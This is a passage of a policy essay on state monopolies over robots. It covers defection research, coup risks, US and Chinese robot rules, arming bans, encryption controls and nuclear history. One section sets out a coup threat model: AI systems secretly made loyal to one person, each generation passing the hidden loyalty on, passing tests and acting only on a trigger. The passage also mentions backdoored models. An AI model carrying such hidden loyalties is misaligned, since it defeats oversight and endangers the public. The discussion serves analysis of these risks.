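In a 2008 article in *International Security*, Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, most of which sought to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. They recorded whether each campaign succeeded and whether the security forces defected, counting only large, systematic breakdowns in carrying out orders, not individual desertions. They estimated that defections made success 46 times more likely in mainly nonviolent campaigns. In violent campaigns, defections made success about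 twice as likely, an effect too small to distinguish from no effect at all.

The figure of 46 multiplies the odds of success rather than the probability. Suppose a campaign without defections has a 20% chance of succeeding and otherwise fails. Its odds are one to four, and multiplying them by 46 gives about 11.5 to one, or a 92% chance of success. That is a huge difference, but it rests on only 94 campaigns. Defections also occurred in only about 52% of the nonviolent campaigns that succeeded. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and bureaucrats may change sides when soldiers do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. Leipzig, where party officials hesitated first, seems to fit this pattern.

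Defections may also result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. Soldiers often abandon a government because it is already losing, and the data include defections up to the end of each campaign. Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causality.

A later study, *Disaggregating Defection* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates, 2025), separates several kinds of disloyalty. It finds that nonviolent campaigns make shirking, open criticism and withdrawal of support more likely, while desertion and side-switching are more common during violent campaigns. Shirking is an underrated form of refusal, because a policeman who reports sick or arrives late helps the protesters without risking a court martial. No government has a reason to build a robot that does the same.

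The wider research programme is also disputed. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011), which expanded the article into a book, concluded that nonviolent campaigns were more than twice as effective as violent ones. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein, 2026) argues that some of the book's results were misreported in ways that favoured this conclusion. *Is Peaceful Resistance Really Better?* (Holbein and Crabtree) adds that modest changes to the statistical model undo the findings. Chenoweth and Stephan published an erratum and corrected tables in April 2026. The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful movements do better than violent ones, whereas the argument from refusal requires only that refusal sometimes stops a ruler, as it did in Moscow. How often this happens is much less certain, and 46 is not a precise measure of it.

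### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists call the ruler's side of this problem the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. In the year 193 the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguard, murdered Emperor Pertinax and sold the throne to the highest bidder. A ruler can avoid this by keeping his guards weak, but then rebels or invaders may overthrow him.

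Rulers have tried paying their guards well, appointing relatives to command them, and splitting them into rival forces, a method called counterbalancing. Each method has drawbacks. Ben Ali kept the army small and favoured the police, so his generals had little reason to defend him when the police lost control of the streets. Assad relied on officers from his own minority and could never fully trust many of his other troops.

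The dilemma gives soldiers bargaining power, which also benefits civilians. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe two resulting restraints on governments. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its forces, those forces may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken both restraints. They compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Similarly, a government with robot soldiers would no longer need its citizens' military service.

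Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of autonomous weapons, applied similar reasoning to dictators in 2016 on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. She starts from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which a leader stays in power by satisfying a "winning coalition", the group whose support he needs. He rewards its members with money, jobs and status. He especially needs to satisfy the people who carry out his violence, because they are dangerous when unhappy. Autonomous weapons don't need to be rewarded, and if they can also recognise faces and draw on data about people's movements and online activity, they can do the work of a large secret police. The leader could then frighten the rest of his coalition instead of rewarding it. Roff concludes that authoritarian governments would have strong incentives to buy such weapons for use at home, even if they couldn't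 develop them.

Roff considers the objection that every leader needs institutions, which are made up of people who want something in return. She accepts that this was true in the past but points out that no regime has yet been able to automate its violence. She also considers whether people would eventually rise up against permanent terror. She concludes, probably correctly, that this would depend on the regime's wealth, foreign aid and technology.

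Automation would reduce the dilemma but not remove it. People would still have to repair the robots, supply them with energy and maintain their software, and technicians who can switch off an army have some of the power generals once had. But there would be far fewer technicians than there are soldiers today, and a ruler could watch or bribe a few hundred people much more easily than a few hundred thousand.

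Well before robots became fully autonomous, they could reduce the need for loyal people. A reader's comment under Roff's article describes riot-control robots that still need remote operators. There would be fewer operators than the police they replaced. They would sit unarmed in a few buildings, and their supervisors would have a digital record of everything they did. A few armed loyalists could then control many operators.

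### Three routes to an obedient force

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most detailed account of how one person could come to command a robot army. It identifies three risk factors: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. All three factors depend on AI far more capable than what existed when the paper was written.

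A machine workforce has singular loyalty if it obeys one leader even when the orders are unlawful. This could happen without anybody planning a coup. In one of the report's scenarios, tension with a rival power leads the armed forces to rush to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which has priority when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out his unlawful orders in some circumstances. Each step would be defensible at the time, because the head of state does have authority over the army and a country that fears an attack has little time for testing.

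Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a secret loyalty would most likely serve the head of a leading AI company. He could first replace his engineers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, with no human engineer left to notice. Each generation would do the same to its successor, and one would eventually design or run the army's robots. The robots would pass the army's tests, perhaps because the company has much better AI than the testers, and behave normally until he called on them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until a trigger appears, but in April 2025 Forethought judged such deception basic and easy to discover.

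A small group with exclusive access to the best AI would have a large advantage over everyone else in designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy. Rising costs may leave only one or two AI developers, or a government may merge the developers into a single project. The project's leaders may then keep the most dangerous systems to themselves on grounds of security. They could use these systems to build a robot force in secret, without human workers who might raise the alarm, or to hack an army's existing robots. They may not need many robots, since, as Forethought notes, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening.

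These factors can reinforce each other. Openly obedient AI systems can insert secret loyalties into other systems, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. A president with a superior AI adviser could ask it which of the army's systems would support him in a coup.

A state monopoly would make singular loyalty more dangerous if a single chain of command controlled every powerful robot in the country. It would not by itself prevent secret loyalty, and a national fleet that ran on one company's software would be a very attractive target for sabotage. Its effect on exclusive access would depend on whether the government also took over AI development. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. It also recommends buying military AI from several suppliers and preventing any one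 person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup. A government could follow this advice and still own every powerful robot in the country.

### Ten units and one program

A calculation illustrates the danger of uniform obedience. Suppose an army has ten equal units, a coup needs eight of them, and each unit independently obeys an unlawful order with probability one half. Of the 1,024 equally likely combinations of obedience and refusal, exactly eight units obey in 45, nine units obey in 10, and all ten obey in 1. The coup therefore succeeds in 56 combinations, or about 5.5% of the time.

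Now suppose all ten units are robots running the same program, which has a 50% chance of obeying the order. Either every unit obeys or none does, so the coup also has a 50% chance of succeeding. That is about nine times the earlier chance, even though each unit is no more likely to obey than before.

Real units do not decide independently. Peace Science Digest's *Does Security Force Fragmentation Make Defections More or Less Likely?* summarises research by Christoph Dworschak, who found that security forces consider who is likely to win before deciding whether to join an uprising. If all ten human units copied one another on one occasion in five, the chance of a successful coup would rise from 5.5% to about 14%, still well below 50%.

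The number of units needed matters even more. If three were enough and the others stayed in their barracks, ten independent units would produce a successful coup about 95% of the time, while an army running a single program would still succeed only 50% of the time. Many real coups are closer to this case, since arresting a cabinet at night does not require most of an army. A ruler might need eight units to hold down a hostile country or to overcome disobedient units that fight back. Diversity also fails to help when every unit is very likely to obey. If each unit obeyed with probability 90%, the independent army would carry out the coup 93% of the time and the uniform one 90%.

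The comparison also leaves out what the plotter can learn in advance. A president who sounds out ten commanders risks one of them reporting him. If he can get a private copy of the robots' program, he can test as many orders as he likes on it and go ahead only if he finds one that works.

### Would robots be worse than soldiers?

Human soldiers have carried out many massacres, and robots would not commit some of their crimes. This argument appeared as early as 2013 in *Near-Term Risk*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. The opening post argues that drones are completely obedient, whereas human soldiers can revolt, which limits what a tyrant can do. One commenter replies that soldiers also torture and rape without orders, whereas a drone will not do so out of boredom or for amusement. The commenter adds that an army can log every order it gives a drone, and that people should demand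 accountable drone warfare instead of opposing all drone warfare. Another participant answers that soldiers find such cruelty much harder when the victims are their own countrymen.

Syria is strong evidence against this last claim, since Assad's security forces tortured thousands of fellow citizens to death. The point about logs is better, but logs are useful only if somebody outside the chain of command can read them, and a ruler who plans to break the law has good reason to prevent this. Robots might therefore reduce crimes soldiers commit on their own initiative while making it easier for rulers to order crimes. Defenders of the refusal argument can accept that soldiers usually obey, because a ruler who thinks there is a one in five chance that his troops will join the crowd may still negotiate.

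Public outrage can also restrain a ruler, even when soldiers obey orders. In November 1991 Indonesian troops fired on a funeral procession in Dili, in occupied East Timor, and killed more than 200 people. The soldiers obeyed, but a British film-maker recorded the massacre, and it caused outrage around the world. Stephan and Chenoweth treat it as the major turning point for the independence movement, which won a referendum in 1999. Using robots instead of soldiers would not have prevented the outrage or what followed, provided that someone could still film them and get the pictures out.

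Strong democracies have kept huge armies under the law for generations, and a defender of a monopoly could also cite this record. According to Forethought, this is partly because the soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. If so, their record is weak evidence about an army without soldiers. Courts, elections and parliamentary control of budgets would remain, but budget control might also weaken, because an unpaid army soon has trouble keeping its soldiers, whereas robots that a government has already bought can keep working until they need spare parts.

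Developers could perhaps build law-following AI that rejects unlawful orders, even from its commander. In principle, it would do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. In the ten-unit example, a single program would be safer than the human army if it obeyed unlawful orders less than 5.5% of the time. Forethought supports the general idea but gives reasons why armies may resist it. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgments to human operators, and officers may not trust a machine to overrule them when the law is unclear. A leader could also use AI to write a legal justification that the robots would accept.

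Machines that can refuse orders may also do so for bad reasons. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because they cannot threaten a machine into compliance, even with their harshest methods. China's leaders could imprison General Xu for disobedience, but they could not coerce a robot that way. This offers some reassurance to people who fear obedient machines, but less to those who fear that robots will act against everyone's orders.

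### What private robots would add

A state monopoly would, almost by definition, leave no other force in the country to resist the government, but private fleets would not necessarily protect anyone. Refusals to use force within the state's own ranks, not private armies, were crucial to saving the marchers in Leipzig, Yeltsin in Moscow and the protesters in Tunisia. Armed rebels eventually overthrew Assad, but only after a long civil war in which they had foreign support and the state lost much of its territory. Wagner, the largest private force to turn on its government in recent years, was not defending liberty.

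The owner of a private robot fleet would also have reasons to side with a would-be dictator, who could offer government contracts or threaten to take away licences. The owner might even want to seize power himself, and Forethought considers the heads of AI companies among the people most likely to try. Private ownership also would not stop a government from building its own obedient army. Most of the refusal argument therefore applies to any state that replaces its soldiers with robots under one command, whether or not companies may own such robots too. The argument supports keeping people in the army, or dividing command, more strongly than it supports letting companies have armies.

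The most important effect of a monopoly may be to make a tyranny last longer. If a government has disarmed every other owner, nobody is left to take advantage of its mistakes. Forethought warns that the leader of a successful coup could replace even his closest allies with machines, that strikes would lose their force once robots did the work, and that he might stay in power indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists takeover by superintelligent AI and takeover by the people who control it as dangers, and urges governments to act early against concentrations of power that would be hard to reverse.

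Such a regime would still need electricity, spare parts and computer chips, some of them probably from abroad. Its leader would also eventually die. A dictator's death has often given officers and officials a chance to change course, and if the robots obeyed only him, none of his successors could command them. But if he had passed the command codes to an heir, power might change hands more smoothly than it ever has with a human army.

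## What states control now and whether a monopoly could be enforced

The United States and China matter most to the robot trade, and neither reserves powerful robots for public authorities. Both restrict which robots may cross their borders, and some American legislators also want to restrict what owners may mount on them. A company can still buy as many unarmed robots of an authorised model as it can afford. A state monopoly would therefore require a new kind of rule, limiting how many robots a private owner may command, and a way to enforce it.

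### The American import ban

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone may import or sell them, and new models of listed equipment cannot get it. CAICT's *United States* (2026), a summary by a Chinese research institute, describes the category as robots that move over land and work at some distance from a human operator, including humanoids and four-legged robots. The FCC had added foreign drones to the list in December 2025.

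The FCC (2026) acted on the findings of security agencies convened by the White House. The agencies concluded that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy, and that hostile parties could use the robots' network connections to spy on people or take control of the robots. The law requires the FCC to list whatever these agencies identify as a risk.

According to LexBlog (2026), "foreign-produced" covers anything that fails the Buy American rules for government purchasing, which include a domestic-content requirement. The maker's nationality doesn't matter, so the ban covers robots that an American company builds abroad, and it might also cover some assembled in the United States from mostly foreign parts. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) that most observers nevertheless think the real target is China.

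The exceptions are large. According to the FCC's fact sheet, shops may keep importing and selling models that are already authorised, and owners may keep the robots they have. Federal agencies may buy any robot. The Department of War, as the government now calls the Department of Defense, can also exempt a foreign robot or a whole class of them if it finds no unacceptable risk.

Authorised foreign robots may also receive software updates until at least 1 January 2029, according to the FCC notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. Allowing updates is sensible in that robots without security patches are easier to hack, but it also leaves open one of the ways someone could commandeer a fleet.

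The military's power to approve foreign models is the closest thing in the American rules to a system of state permission for robots. But once the Department of War has approved a humanoid model, the approval does not limit who may buy it or how many they may buy, so a private security firm may buy fifty thousand.

Congress has considered limits on the government's own robot purchases. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, announced the American Security Robotics Act in 2026. The American Bazaar reports that it would stop federal agencies from buying or operating ground robots made by companies from China and other adversaries, perhaps with exceptions for research and testing. Legislators have also put similar limits into the annual defence bill. These measures restrict the state more than private owners, since a warehouse could keep using a Chinese robot that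 an army base could not buy.

### China's export licences

China will require export licences for certain legged robots, joints and software from 29 December 2026. Its commerce ministry and customs administration announced the controls on 30 November, and the ministry cited military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal.

Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* (2026) gives the fullest account of the thresholds. They include a weight of at least 80 kilograms with batteries or 65 without, a top speed of 20 kilometres an hour, a range of 15 kilometres, and the ability to jump 60 centimetres or climb over a 30-centimetre obstacle. The ability to work in extreme heat or cold and radio or satellite communication also count. Robots with wheels on their legs have higher thresholds for speed, range, jumping and climbing. Boston Dynamics' Atlas, at 90 kilograms,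 would exceed the weight threshold if a Chinese firm made it. The R1, a small humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree, weighs less than 30 kilograms.

It is still unclear how many humanoids will need a licence. Global Times reports that a robot needs one if it meets any one of the criteria. Read literally, this would cover a toy-sized walking robot with a Wi-Fi connection. That is hard to reconcile with a statement by UBTech, a large humanoid maker, that the rules will not directly affect its business. Global Times also mentions an exemption for some two-legged robots, but *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes two-legged machines as covered.

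The controls on components are more precise. A joint needs a licence if it was designed for one of the controlled robots, produces more than 200 newton-metres of torque (turning force), and produces more than 100 newton-metres per kilogram of its own weight. Two hundred newton-metres is about the torque of a 20-kilogram weight hung from the end of a one-metre bar. A joint that produces 250 newton-metres would need a licence only if it weighed less than 2.5 kilograms. The software controls cover operating systems, simulators, training systems and platforms that connect robots to remote servers. A separate list of technologies includes dexterous hands and methods for coordinating swarms.

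The licence requirement still allows exports, and the ministry has promised to approve applications that meet its conditions, according to ETV Bharat's *China Imposes Export Controls On Legged Robots, Related Technologies* (2026). But China can now delay or refuse licences. *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that China may intend to exploit its near-monopoly in many robot supply chains.

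A licence refusal would be expensive for foreign manufacturers but probably wouldn't put them out of business. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the actuators for one humanoid, the devices that move its limbs, cost about $22,000 from China and $58,000 from elsewhere. For 50,000 robots, the difference is $1.8 billion. That might ruin a start-up, but a company of Tesla's size could pay it. The licences also apply only to exports, so they don't limit what a company inside China may own.

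### Bans on arming robots

Several American states have tried to pass arming bans, and Massachusetts has come close. The text of the Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, which supporters call the Responsible Robotics Act, contains three prohibitions:

1. Nobody may knowingly make, modify, sell, transfer, possess or operate a robot that carries a weapon.
2. Nobody may use a robot to threaten a crime or to criminally harass someone.
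3. Nobody may use a robot to physically restrain a person, or try to.

The bill covers drones as well as ground robots, and it counts pepper spray and rubber bullets as weapons. Anyone convicted of an arming offence would spend at least 18 months in custody, or at least ten years for a fourth offence. Using a robot to threaten or restrain someone would carry up to two and a half years for a first offence. Victims could also sue.

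The Department of Defense and the Massachusetts National Guard would be exempt, as would defence companies acting within the scope of a federal contract or a waiver from the state's attorney general. The attorney general could also grant waivers for education, entertainment and testing defences against armed robots. Police could use armed robots to dispose of explosives, or to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They would need a warrant to send an armed robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter, and would have to report each use to the state every quarter.

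The Massachusetts House of Representatives passed the bill, H.5444, by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. Introducing it on the floor, Michael Day mentioned a Tennessee man arrested while preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who had planned to explode one at a pride parade (Athol Daily News, 2026). On 16 July the bill, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*, was still with the Senate Committee on Ways and Means (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026), and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. It had probably not become law by late November. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation on 30 November, finds no laws that protect Americans from armed police robots (Guariglia, 2026), and H.5444 would have been such a law. An earlier version lapsed at the end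 of 2024 (BillTrack50, 2024).

New York's bill, also called the Responsible Robotics Act, is similar in substance but relies on fines. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes penalties of $25,000 to $100,000 for civilians who arm robots, with exceptions for defence contractors and some police uses. The bill had not passed when the article was written. A fine of that size would deter a hobbyist who wants to film a flamethrower on a robot dog, but a large security company could treat it as a business expense. The company's managers are more likely to worry about prison. A 2018 federal law already forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the aviation regulator's permission, but it does not apply to robots on the ground.

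These bills deal with an owner who bolts a rifle to a robot. In Massachusetts, an unarmed fleet of any size would stay lawful until its owner used it to threaten or restrain people, and by then the police might be unable to stop it. The bill may also be too strict in some ordinary cases. A care robot that held a confused patient back from a busy road would apparently break the rule against restraint.

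### Limits on the state's own robots

On 7 July 2016 a gunman killed five police officers in Dallas. After hours of negotiation failed, the police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge. American police had never killed anyone with a robot before. People made the decision and steered the robot. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers, but the police had improvised the method during the emergency.

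H.5444 would probably make a repetition illegal in Massachusetts. Its text lets police use armed robots against imminent threats only to destroy property, though press reports describe the exemption as covering imminent threats in general. A court might still excuse officers who had no other way to save lives. Popular Science mentions two bills that go further: one in Montana to stop anyone, including local police, from arming robots, and one in Rhode Island to stop police from acquiring robot dogs and drones at all. California's legislature unanimously approved an arming ban in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it would have restricted useful police robots too much, according to an article on the legal news site Mondaq.

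A 2021 California law requires police to get approval from elected officials for military equipment, so San Francisco's police had to submit a policy on their robots. On 29 November 2022, the city's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill as a last resort when lives were at risk. After protests, the board voted on 6 December to prohibit lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee.

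This is good evidence that public authorities can be accountable for their robots. A private security company would not have had to hold a public vote, and people who disliked its policy could not have threatened to remove its directors. But the supervisors voted only because state law required the police to ask them.

Public pressure can also fade. In 2021 New York City's police ended an early contract for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, after an outcry over its use in the Bronx. City council members proposed a ban on arming police robots. Human Rights Watch's *Don't Arm Robots in Policing* recommended the proposal as a model, arguing that a manufacturer's contract terms were not enough. In 2023 the police signed a new Spot contract worth an estimated $750,000.

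Local limits have little effect on federal forces, because states generally cannot regulate federal operations. If the US immigration agency carries out its 2026 plan to buy Spot robots, Congress and the federal courts will have the main say over how agents may use them. A national monopoly would give most power over robots to the level of government that city councils and state legislatures are least able to restrain.

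### What a monopoly would have to control

If a government went beyond these measures and banned large private fleets, it would for now find the ban much easier to enforce for humanoids than for small drones. Worldwide humanoid shipments are still in the tens of thousands a year, few enough for a small office to register. Ukraine alone reported making about 2.2 million small drones in 2024, many of them cheap enough for a private buyer and small enough to fit in a rucksack.

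Officials could instead try to control the parts, but batteries are a poor choice because a robot builder who could not buy them could take the cells out of electric cars. Tesla has given the capacity of an Optimus battery as 2.3 kilowatt-hours. A typical electric car holds about 60 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 26 robots, and carmakers sell more than ten million electric cars a year. Small electric motors are just as common, since drone motors are much like those in model aircraft.

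Chips are somewhat easier to control because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. A government could ask those factories to report large orders from robot companies. But a humanoid can probably use the same kind of processor as a driverless car, and a simple drone can fly on a circuit board that costs less than a restaurant meal. Strict control would burden the car and electronics industries and still not cover the cheapest weapons.

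Strong, light joints may be the best parts to control, because few other products need them. A government could use thresholds like China's to avoid licensing every motor. A legged robot probably needs this much torque mainly in its hips and knees, so an order for 200,000 such joints would attract attention. But inspectors who looked only for these joints would miss robots that run on wheels or tracks, including Ukraine's ground vehicles, the ground robots used most in war.

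Software is the hardest part to control, because anyone who has a copy can make another for almost nothing. It can also make robots that people already own more dangerous. The US government once tried to reserve for itself a technology that could be copied just as easily.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. For much of the twentieth century it was mainly a military and diplomatic tool, and the United States regulated its export under the same rules as weapons. By the early 1990s banks, businesses and computer users wanted it too. The government let companies export weak versions freely, usually with 40-bit keys, and required a licence for strong ones. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country.

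In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for strong encryption, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent about three years deciding whether he had illegally exported a munition, and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's code as a book. The export rules did not cover printed books, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version of PGP back into working software.

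In 1993 the government also tried a compromise, announcing the Clipper chip. The chip gave telephones strong encryption, but two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed how users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. Few people bought the phones, and the government abandoned the plan.

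The permitted versions were soon no longer secure. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1995 a French researcher found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on spare computers. Foreign firms sold stronger products, and by 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the US government lifted most of its restrictions on commercial encryption.

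Because of the controls, American software sold abroad had weak encryption by default for most of the decade, which presumably helped intelligence agencies. But people who badly wanted strong encryption could still get it, including any criminals who knew where to look, while ordinary customers were less safe. The weak encryption remained a risk after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

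A government that tried to reserve robot software for itself would probably have a similar experience. Universities and companies in many countries write it, some of them publish it, and a single leak could not be undone. China's new licences for robot operating systems and training systems face this difficulty, although they may slow foreign firms that depend on Chinese suppliers for updates and support.

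Robot bodies are harder to copy and distribute than software. A person with the complete plans for a humanoid still needs joints, machine tools, workers and money. Each additional robot costs thousands of dollars, while another copy of PGP cost practically nothing. Police can also seize a robot and be sure that its owner no longer has it. The encryption case is therefore a strong argument against any monopoly that depends on keeping software secret, but a much weaker one against a limit on large fleets.

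### Cheap drones and large fleets

Some writers think that the state's monopoly of legitimate force is already weakening. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in The New Atlantis, starts from two attacks in June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks and used them to strike bombers as far away as Siberia. Israel launched small explosive drones from inside Iran at Iranian radars and missile sites. The essay argues that rebels, terrorists and even ordinary people will be able to carry out similar attacks, because the machines are cheap and the software is easy to get. A state's claim to rule depends partly on keeping people safe, so a state that could not prevent such attacks would lose legitimacy. In weak states, companies or warlords might then take over keeping order.

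Governments carried out both attacks, so they are weak evidence of what individuals can do. Ukraine says its operation took a year and a half to prepare, and the operation relied on a national intelligence service. The two American plots mentioned in the Massachusetts debate are better evidence, and both men failed. One successful attack on a substation could still do great damage, but a lone bomber, like a burglar, doesn't break the state's monopoly as Weber defines it.

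Myanmar gives the argument better support. In late 2023 an alliance of rebel groups used cheap, modified commercial drones to help overrun a large number of army posts in the north, taking territory from a government that many of its people already hated. The rebels' advantage shrank after the state used its larger budget to buy many drones of its own, and the army has since retaken some of the towns it lost.

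The New Atlantis essay itself predicts that strong states will survive by hardening their borders and watching their citizens more closely. To stop every private owner from assembling a few dozen armed drones, a government would have to monitor purchases of ordinary parts, and perhaps what people read and say to each other. Enforcing a monopoly would therefore require many of the powers that its opponents fear, and the government would probably still miss some drones.

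Large fleets are a more realistic target because they still depend on large factories. Tesla could not easily hide mass production at its Fremont factory, which is well known and would need thousands of deliveries and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the robots leaving the building and ask who bought them. Few companies can field tens of thousands of robots, and most of those need banks, insurers and public contracts, so a government could put pressure on them in several ways before resorting to force.

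Monitoring factories has limits, though. Most humanoids come from China, so other governments would have to count them at the border, and smugglers could bring in parts separately. Ukraine's drone industry includes hundreds of firms, many of them small, which suggests that flying robots can be built without a large factory like the one in Fremont. Inspectors may also know exactly how many robots a factory makes without knowing who will command them. One person could secretly control ten companies that each own 5,000 robots, and the companies would look harmless in a register. A manufacturer may also still be able to update robots it no longer owns.

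A register of owners would therefore not be enough. Officials would also have to know who can send instructions to each fleet and who can change its software, and check this regularly, because control can pass to someone else in an afternoon. Financial regulators face a similar task when they trace the real owners of shell companies, and they have had mixed success. Tracing control of robots would be easier in one respect, because a large fleet has to get its orders or updates from servers, which inspectors could examine. A government that confined its monopoly to large fleets could do most of this work in factories, ports and company control rooms, and would have less reason to search private homes.

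## The record of state control over nuclear weapons

The American government's monopoly on nuclear technology is the closest precedent for exclusive state control of powerful robots. It began in 1946, before there was a private nuclear industry, and at first it covered far more than bombs. Over the next three decades Congress gave up much of the monopoly but never allowed private ownership of nuclear weapons. Its history is therefore evidence about both a very wide monopoly and a narrow one.

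### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency with five commissioners, and gave it ownership of all fissile material in the country (the plutonium or enriched uranium that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb). The government compensated anyone who already owned some. Hospitals and laboratories could obtain small amounts from the AEC but could not own them.

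The Commission also owned the factories that made the material. Private firms could run them under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford in Washington State, if they reported to the Commission and accepted frequent inspections. The state could therefore keep its monopoly while company employees ran its plants and handled its plutonium.

Private people could not make or acquire an atomic weapon, or possess fissile material, without the Commission's permission. A landowner could mine uranium ore without a licence but needed one to sell more than a trivial amount. To allow research, Congress let laboratories own equipment that produced fissile material if the Commission thought the equipment was too slow to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. No applicant could obtain enough fissile material for a bomb from the Commission's own stocks. These rules set limits on quantity,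 and a state monopoly on robots would need a similar limit on the size of private fleets.

Congress tried to control knowledge as well. The Act classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it for power as restricted data until the Commission decided that publication was safe. This applied no matter who had discovered the information, so a physicist's own calculations could qualify. Anyone who passed on restricted data to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. The Act also cancelled patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and compensated their owners.

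The main reason for this control was national security, which the Act puts above every other aim. Congress also declared that nobody could yet determine how civilian atomic energy would affect society, and that it expected to revise the law. The official history, *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), adds that growing tension with the Soviet Union led Congress to emphasise secrecy and weapons production. It calls the result a "virtual Government monopoly".

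The Act gave the bombs to the civilian Commission, not the army. The Commission could build them only with the President's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the President could order it to hand them over to the armed forces. At first, then, civilians held the bombs that the armed forces would use. This separation weakened during the 1950s, when presidents moved most of the stockpile into military custody.

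People often cite the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as the legal basis for the President's authority to order a nuclear attack, but the Act does not mention the use of weapons at all, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In practice, that authority went to the President alone. A law on robots could regulate ownership in as much detail as the Act did and still leave command authority to custom.

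### How Congress loosened the monopoly

By 1954 the Cold War was pushing Congress toward loosening state control. According to Walker and Wellock, officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would lead the way in nuclear power and win prestige and allies. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies own reactors under licence and ended the government's monopoly on technical data. The government still owned the fuel, but offered to lend it free for seven years to attract companies. By August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans to build nuclear plants.

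Ten years later, the U.S. Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) also let companies own the nuclear material used as fuel, though the Commission kept its power to regulate it. When he signed the bill on 26 August 1964, President Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, described compulsory government ownership as "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". Private ownership of power-reactor fuel, which the law had forbidden 27 years earlier, became compulsory after a transition that ended in 1973.

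An electricity company that owned its uranium fuel was still a long way from having a bomb. Fuel for a power station is usually enriched to less than 5%, while weapons normally use uranium enriched to about 90%, and the government kept the plants that could have enriched the fuel to that level.

The 1954 Act also gave the AEC the conflicting jobs of building weapons, promoting nuclear power and protecting the public from its dangers. The conflict harmed the AEC's handling of safety tests in 1970 and 1971. Researchers tested a small model of the emergency cooling system meant to stop a reactor from melting, and about 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break that had caused the leak, without reaching the core. The model's core was only nine inches long, against 144 in a real reactor, so the test did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC was under pressure to license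 plants faster and was seeking support for a new type of reactor. It tried to keep the results from the public and even withheld them from the congressional committee that supervised it.

Critics compared the arrangement to a fox guarding a henhouse. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) recounts that President Gerald Ford signed a law on 11 October 1974 that split the Commission in two. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety regulation, while research and development went to an energy agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

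The reform fixed only part of the problem, because the weapons factories went to the energy agency, which continued to run them and largely judged their safety itself. A government that both owned and inspected every powerful robot would also be tempted to judge its own robots leniently.

### The plan for international ownership

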